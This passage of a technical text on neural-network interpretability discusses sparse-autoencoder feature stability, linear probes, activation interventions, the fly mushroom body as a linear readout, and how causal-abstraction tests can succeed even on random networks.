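In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 units. They counted a unit as reappearing in another run if one of that run's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the unit's own. The average unit reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most units reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

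Removing the stable units, which kept reappearing, damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many of the units that almost never reappeared. The units that almost never reappeared fired less often and mostly responded to surface features of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for the stable units.

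Whether a unit reappears in a second run depends on the width of the code and on how researchers match the units. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found matches for 92% of the units in a code of 512 units, 87% in one of 4,096, and 55% in one of 32,768. Chanin cites an earlier study in which runs shared only about 30% of their units. A researcher who makes a claim about a specific unit in a wide code should check whether that unit reappears, rather than rely on an average from another autoencoder.

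A unit that fails to reappear is not necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable units of different runs span similar subspaces, so the runs may be describing the same part of the activations with different directions. Stable units may still reflect the text more than the model, since single-token units could also reappear in every run on a randomised model. Stability therefore complements the random-model control but does not replace it.

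## Test whether the network uses what the probe reads

Shen and colleagues count 34 output neurons that read the fly's 2,000 Kenyon cells, so at any one time those neurons can compute at most 34 different weighted sums of the code. A researcher can fit a probe for a great many smooth properties of an odour, but the fly computes hardly any of them. The last of the four claims about representation is that the network uses the property. To test that claim, we have to change the activations and watch the output.

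### Remove, add or swap

The simplest intervention removes what the probe reads. If w is the probe's weight vector, we replace the activations z with

z′ = z − ((w · z) / ‖w‖²) w

Now w · z′ is zero for every input, so the probe always predicts its constant b. If the network relied on w · z, its output should get worse in ways related to the property.

If the output doesn't change when we remove the probe's direction, that is weaker evidence, because the network may recover the property in another way. In the 8-unit circle code, the probe for the cosine has weights proportional to cos θ_j. After we remove that direction, no linear probe can predict the cosine at all. But each of the eight arcs still has its own activation vector, so a nonlinear later layer could recover the cosine as accurately as before.

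A second intervention adds to the direction. To move the probe's prediction from y to a new value y*, Bhardwaj and colleagues use

z̃ = z + ((y* − y) / ‖w‖²) w

The probe will now predict y* by arithmetic alone, so its prediction is not evidence about the network. For that evidence, we instead compare the network's current output with its output for a real input whose true value is y*.

In a swap, y* is the probe's prediction for a second input, which keeps the shift to a realistic size. If the two inputs differ only in the property, the swap should change the output to the one for the second input.

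All three interventions need a comparison with shifts of the same length in random directions, because any large enough disturbance will change the output. This control is weak in a wide code. If 34 neurons read 2,000 units, a random direction has on average only 1.7% of its squared length within the directions they read, so most random shifts will do little. A stronger control shifts the code by the same length along the difference between the codes of two arbitrary inputs, or along the direction of a probe fitted to a meaningless smooth label. We should also check that outputs unrelated to the property stay the same.

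### Codes that no input could produce

A winner-take-all code makes these interventions harder to interpret. On the circle, an input at 60° switches on the units at 45° and 90° and leaves the other six at zero. Removing the cosine direction leaves six of the eight units with values other than 0 or 1, two of them negative. In a code of the fly's size, adding a probe direction would give small positive or negative values to nearly all of the 1,900 cells that should be silent.

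No input produces such a vector, so the layers that receive it have never processed anything like it. If the output changes, the change may be an abnormal response to an abnormal code. If the output stays the same, later thresholds may have discarded many small values that would have mattered together.

Reapplying the k-winner-take-all rule after the shift doesn't solve this. Eight units form 28 possible pairs, but only the 8 pairs of neighbours on the circle fire together. A shifted code could have the units at 0° and 180° active, which is the right number of winners but corresponds to no input.

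Changing the input to the expansion and letting the competition choose the winners is safer because it always gives a code the network can produce, although other properties of the input may change too. Swapping whole codes between inputs also gives only codes the network can produce. But if later layers receive nothing except the code, a complete swap gives the output for the other input, so the input pairs must be chosen to isolate the property.

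*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls an intervention input-restricted if the values it swaps in come from running the network on other inputs. This rules out arbitrary values, but the swapped part and the rest of the code may still form a combination that no single input could produce.

### The fly does read its code with weighted sums

In the fly, we know a good deal about what reads the code. *The cellular architecture of memory modules in Drosophila supports stochastic input integration* (Hafez, Escribano and colleagues, 2023) describes a computer model of one output neuron, based on its wiring and on electrical recordings. The neuron receives 12,770 synapses from 948 Kenyon cells, or about 13 from each. The voltage change at a synapse varies about 30-fold with the synapse's position, but every synapse has almost the same effect on the cell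 body. A Kenyon cell's weight is therefore nearly proportional to the number of synapses it makes onto the neuron.

One active Kenyon cell raised the model neuron's voltage by 0.37 millivolts on average. Fifty active cells, about as many of its inputs as an odour would activate, raised it by 15.2 millivolts, compared with 18.5 if their effects had added up. A 25% change in the number of active cells or in the strength of their synapses changed the voltage by about 20%. The voltage is therefore close to a weighted sum of the inputs, with some saturation. Part of this linearity comes from the model's assumption of a passive membrane, but the recordings also showed voltage changing in proportion to the injected current.

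Each output neuron receives input from only some of the Kenyon cells. *A connectome of a learning and memory center in the adult Drosophila* lists eight output neurons that each receive input from between 168 and 949 of them. A probe fitted to all the Kenyon cells can put weight on many that don't connect to a given output neuron.

*Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* (Parnas, Manoim and Lin, 2024) describes how learning changes the weights. Punishment releases dopamine onto the synapses of output neurons that promote approach. Synapses from Kenyon cells active at that moment weaken, so the odour attracts the fly less. Rewards weaken synapses onto neurons that promote avoidance. The paper compares this to drawing a plane that divides rewarded odours from punished ones, which is what a linear classifier does.

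Experiments support each link in this chain:

- *Aversive Learning and Appetitive Motivation Toggle Feed-Forward Inhibition* paired a minute of an odour with 12 electric shocks. Afterwards, the odour drove an approach-promoting output neuron less strongly.
- *Inhibitory muscarinic acetylcholine receptors enhance aversive olfactory learning in adult Drosophila* reports that reducing one receptor in the Kenyon cells prevented this change.
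- *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection* found that artificially activating particular output neurons attracts or repels flies. The direction was generally opposite to that of the memories formed at those neurons' inputs, as we would expect if learning weakens the inputs.

The actual learning rule is more complicated than uniform weakening. *Dopamine-Dependent Plasticity Is Heterogeneously Expressed by Presynaptic Calcium Activity across Individual Boutons* found that signals grew at some contacts and shrank at others, even along the same Kenyon cell.

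### What happens when the code is less sparse

Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014), in *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination*, tested whether the fly needs a sparse code by blocking the output of the APL neuron, which normally limits how many Kenyon cells fire. The Kenyon cells' responses became broader, and different odours produced more similar patterns. The flies could still learn to distinguish dissimilar odours, but not similar ones (two mixtures of the same chemicals in ratios of 1:4 and 4:1).

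This result is about the readouts the fly can learn, which may be fewer than those that exist. Suppose two odours each activate 100 Kenyon cells, and punishment with the first odour reduces the weights of all its active cells to zero. If the odours share 10 cells, the output neuron's response to the second odour falls by 10%. If they share 80, it falls by 80%, and the fly treats the two odours almost alike. A probe could still separate them perfectly by putting all its weight on the cells they don't share. A good probe score on an overlapping code would therefore overstate how well the fly can learn to tell the odours apart with this learning rule.

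Other manipulations of the APL neuron had different effects. *A single GABAergic neuron mediates feedback of odor-evoked signals* reports that reducing the neuron's inhibitory transmitter improved simple odour learning in adult flies but impaired learning when a second round of training reversed which odour to avoid. The duration of a manipulation may also matter, because the circuit adapts. In *Conflicting adaptations in an inhibitory feedback circuit*, artificially stimulating Kenyon cells for a day reduced their excitation, but their odour responses mostly stayed the same because inhibition had also fallen. The drop in excitation became visible only when the researchers quickly blocked the APL neuron.

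*Activity of Defined Mushroom Body Output Neurons Underlies Learned Olfactory Behavior* found that blocking single output channels radically changed how untrained flies responded to odours, although earlier experiments that blocked all the outputs at once had found no apparent effect. The proposed explanation is that the channels have opposing effects on behaviour that normally cancel out. Removing a property from an entire layer of an artificial network could likewise leave the output unchanged even though several later components use that property, so it is worth intervening on each component's input separately.

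The result can also depend on the choice of behavioural test. Parnas and colleagues describe flies that learned to avoid an odour A. The flies distinguished A from a similar odour A′ when choosing directly between the two, but when choosing between A′ and an unrelated odour, they avoided A′ as if it were A. Someone who ran only the second test might conclude that flies cannot use the difference between A and A′.

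### Must a transformer's features be linear?

Supporters of linear probes can argue that transformers, the networks behind most language models, resemble the fly in this respect. Each layer adds its output to a vector of activations called the residual stream, and later components read that stream through matrices. One matrix determines what an attention head copies from other tokens, and another, the unembedding, turns the final activations into a score for every possible next token. If later components can only take weighted sums, they can't use a feature until it is available as a weighted sum.

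Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, turn this argument into a theorem. They assume that layers add to the residual stream, that the attention and unembedding maps are linear, and that the same weights apply at every token position. They call a feature f communicable if at least two contexts share a value of it and some readout of the linear map's output gives that value. For a linear map W and activations h(c) in context c, this means that

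φ · W h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c

for some vector φ and function g. The theorem then says that the information about f lies in a subspace that is the same in every context.

To prove this, we set w_f = Wᵀφ, which turns the left side into w_f · h(c). Any two contexts with the same value of f have the same w_f · h(c), so the difference between their activations is orthogonal to w_f. This readout therefore depends only on the activations' component along w_f.

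The Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem shows less than its name suggests. The proof shows only that one fixed direction linearly decodes a communicable feature in all contexts, which the definition of a communicable feature already requires. The function g must also assign different numbers to different values of f, because otherwise φ = 0 and g = 0 would satisfy the equation for any feature. The assumptions leave out the normalisation step that standard transformers apply before these maps.

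The step from "used" to "communicable" needs support, because components that begin with weighted sums can go on to compute nonlinear functions of them. For example, one unit can compute (x₁ + x₂)² and another (x₁ − x₂)². The difference between their outputs is 4x₁x₂, whose sign is the exclusive-or label that no linear probe on x could read. A defender can correctly reply that these units read only two sums, both linearly readable. But this guarantees only that a linear probe can read the sums the components use, which need not match any concept a researcher has named.

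Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output. The transformer was right about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some training runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe also succeeded. So when the part of a network that reads the activations is nonlinear, it can use information that a linear probe mostly misses. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for the part of attention that determines which tokens the model attends to.

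Even if a probe could read every property a network uses, it might also read properties the network doesn't use. Suppose a network uses 10 of 100 candidate properties, and a probe can read all 10. If the probe can also read 80 of the other 90, as might happen with a wide random code, only 11% of the readable properties are used. If it can read just 5 of the others, 67% are used. We can't infer from the architectural argument how many unused properties are readable. The argument would be more helpful for interpreting a failed probe, since purely linear readers could not use a property that no linear probe can read.

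In the same paper, Saurez and colleagues tested sentences that hint at one of five countries, using the activations for each country's name as a ready-made probe direction. In the language model Mistral-7B, this identified the country 81% of the time at the best attention head, while the model's own scores for the five names ranked the right country first only 34% of the time. Choosing the best of many heads inflates the first figure somewhat, and another prompt might have improved the second, but much of the readable information apparently did not reach the answer.

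### Decodable but not steerable

Bhardwaj and colleagues define three stages from reading a property to showing that a network uses it. A property is weakly decodable if a probe predicts it on new inputs of the same kind. It is strongly decodable if the same probe stays accurate, without retraining, on inputs that have been edited to change the property. It is steerable if shifting the activations along w makes the model act as it would for an input with the new value. By these definitions, task progress in π0.5, the robot model discussed earlier, was weakly decodable but not steerable at the first layer.

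The first-layer probe also failed the test of strong decodability, because its output did not respond to changes in the instruction. The retrained probe at layer 10 did respond, but it only partly meets the definition because its training data included swapped instructions. Its response still shows that the middle layers contain information about whether the instruction fits the scene. Across those layers, swapping the object raised the probe's estimate of the fraction of the task remaining by about 0.3 on average.

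The robot's actions hardly depended on that information. In a fruit-picking task, the researchers replaced the target fruit's name with the name of another fruit in the scene, and the robot still reached for the original fruit in all 10 episodes. When they swapped the positions of the target and another object, the robot grasped the correct object in only 3 of 18 episodes and otherwise reached for the old location. The retrained probe therefore responded to a change in the instruction that didn't affect which fruit the robot reached for. These episodes come from a single task, and the instruction may matter more in others.

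The evidence against steerability is narrower. It comes from five demonstrations with five injections each, and Bhardwaj and colleagues note that they tested only one direction, one layer and one size of shift. The direction also came from the first-layer probe, which did not respond to the instruction, so we don't know whether the layer-10 direction would steer the robot. Probes at the later layers showed no change, but this doesn't prove that the added vector disappeared, because each probe has its own w and can't detect a vector at right angles to it.

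### Causal tests can also succeed on random networks

Interventions can mislead researchers about what a network computes, in the same way probes can, if the researchers have too much freedom in choosing what to change. Sutter and colleagues show this for causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm.

Suppose the algorithm has an intermediate variable, such as whether two parts of the input are equal. The researcher looks for a reversible function, called an alignment map, that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which represent that variable. The test swaps those coordinates between two inputs, converts the result back into activations and runs the rest of the network. The score is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's output with the variable swapped in the same way. Researchers train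 the map to make this score high.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network if five conditions hold:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
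5. The network solves the task.

The result is less surprising given that an unrestricted map can carry out the algorithm itself. Since every input has its own activation vector, the map can in effect look up the input and write the algorithm's variable into the chosen coordinates. It can then send every swapped combination to some activation vector that leads to the required output.

A k-winner-take-all code violates the second condition when inputs vary continuously, because all inputs in one arc of the circle share a code. On a finite dataset, a wide code may give every input its own pattern, so the same trick could work. An unrestricted map could also send swaps to codes that no input produces.

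Trained maps came close to this in practice. One experiment used small networks that take two pairs of vectors and output true if the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. Nonlinear maps scored over 80% even on networks with random weights. On trained networks, they reached nearly perfect scores at every layer, while linear maps did much worse at the third layer. But for one algorithm, which only copies part of the input before answering, all maps stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear map was too small, since the theorem guarantees that a map exists but not that training will find it.

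A second experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. After a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar", the model had to complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm's variable recorded the order in which the names appeared. Nonlinear maps scored 100% on models of every size with random weights, although these models could not do the task. The two smallest models never learned the task. After training, the maps could still align them with the algorithm, but less accurately than before.

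One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. In the 410-million-weight model, linear maps scored well only once training had taught the model the task, so their scores tracked its ability much more closely. Allowing only linear maps therefore makes the test somewhat informative, because they can fail. But the restriction assumes that the network encodes the variable linearly, which is often part of what researchers want to find out. Sutter and colleagues recommend it only when there is independent reason to believe this. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn some of the task itself.

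Requiring the map to work on new material also restricts the test. The nonlinear map scored low when the training and test sentences used different names, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names. This restriction does not assume a linear encoding, but passing it would not rule out every shortcut.

Restricting the map to linear functions rules out less on a wide random expansion than on a dense layer, because a linear function of the code can be a complicated function of the input. The trained mask in the causal editing test for sparse autoencoders gives researchers a similar freedom to combine units. Researchers who report a causal score on a sparse code should therefore also run the test on an untrained network, with a map trained in the same way, and report results on names or objects that were not used to fit the map.
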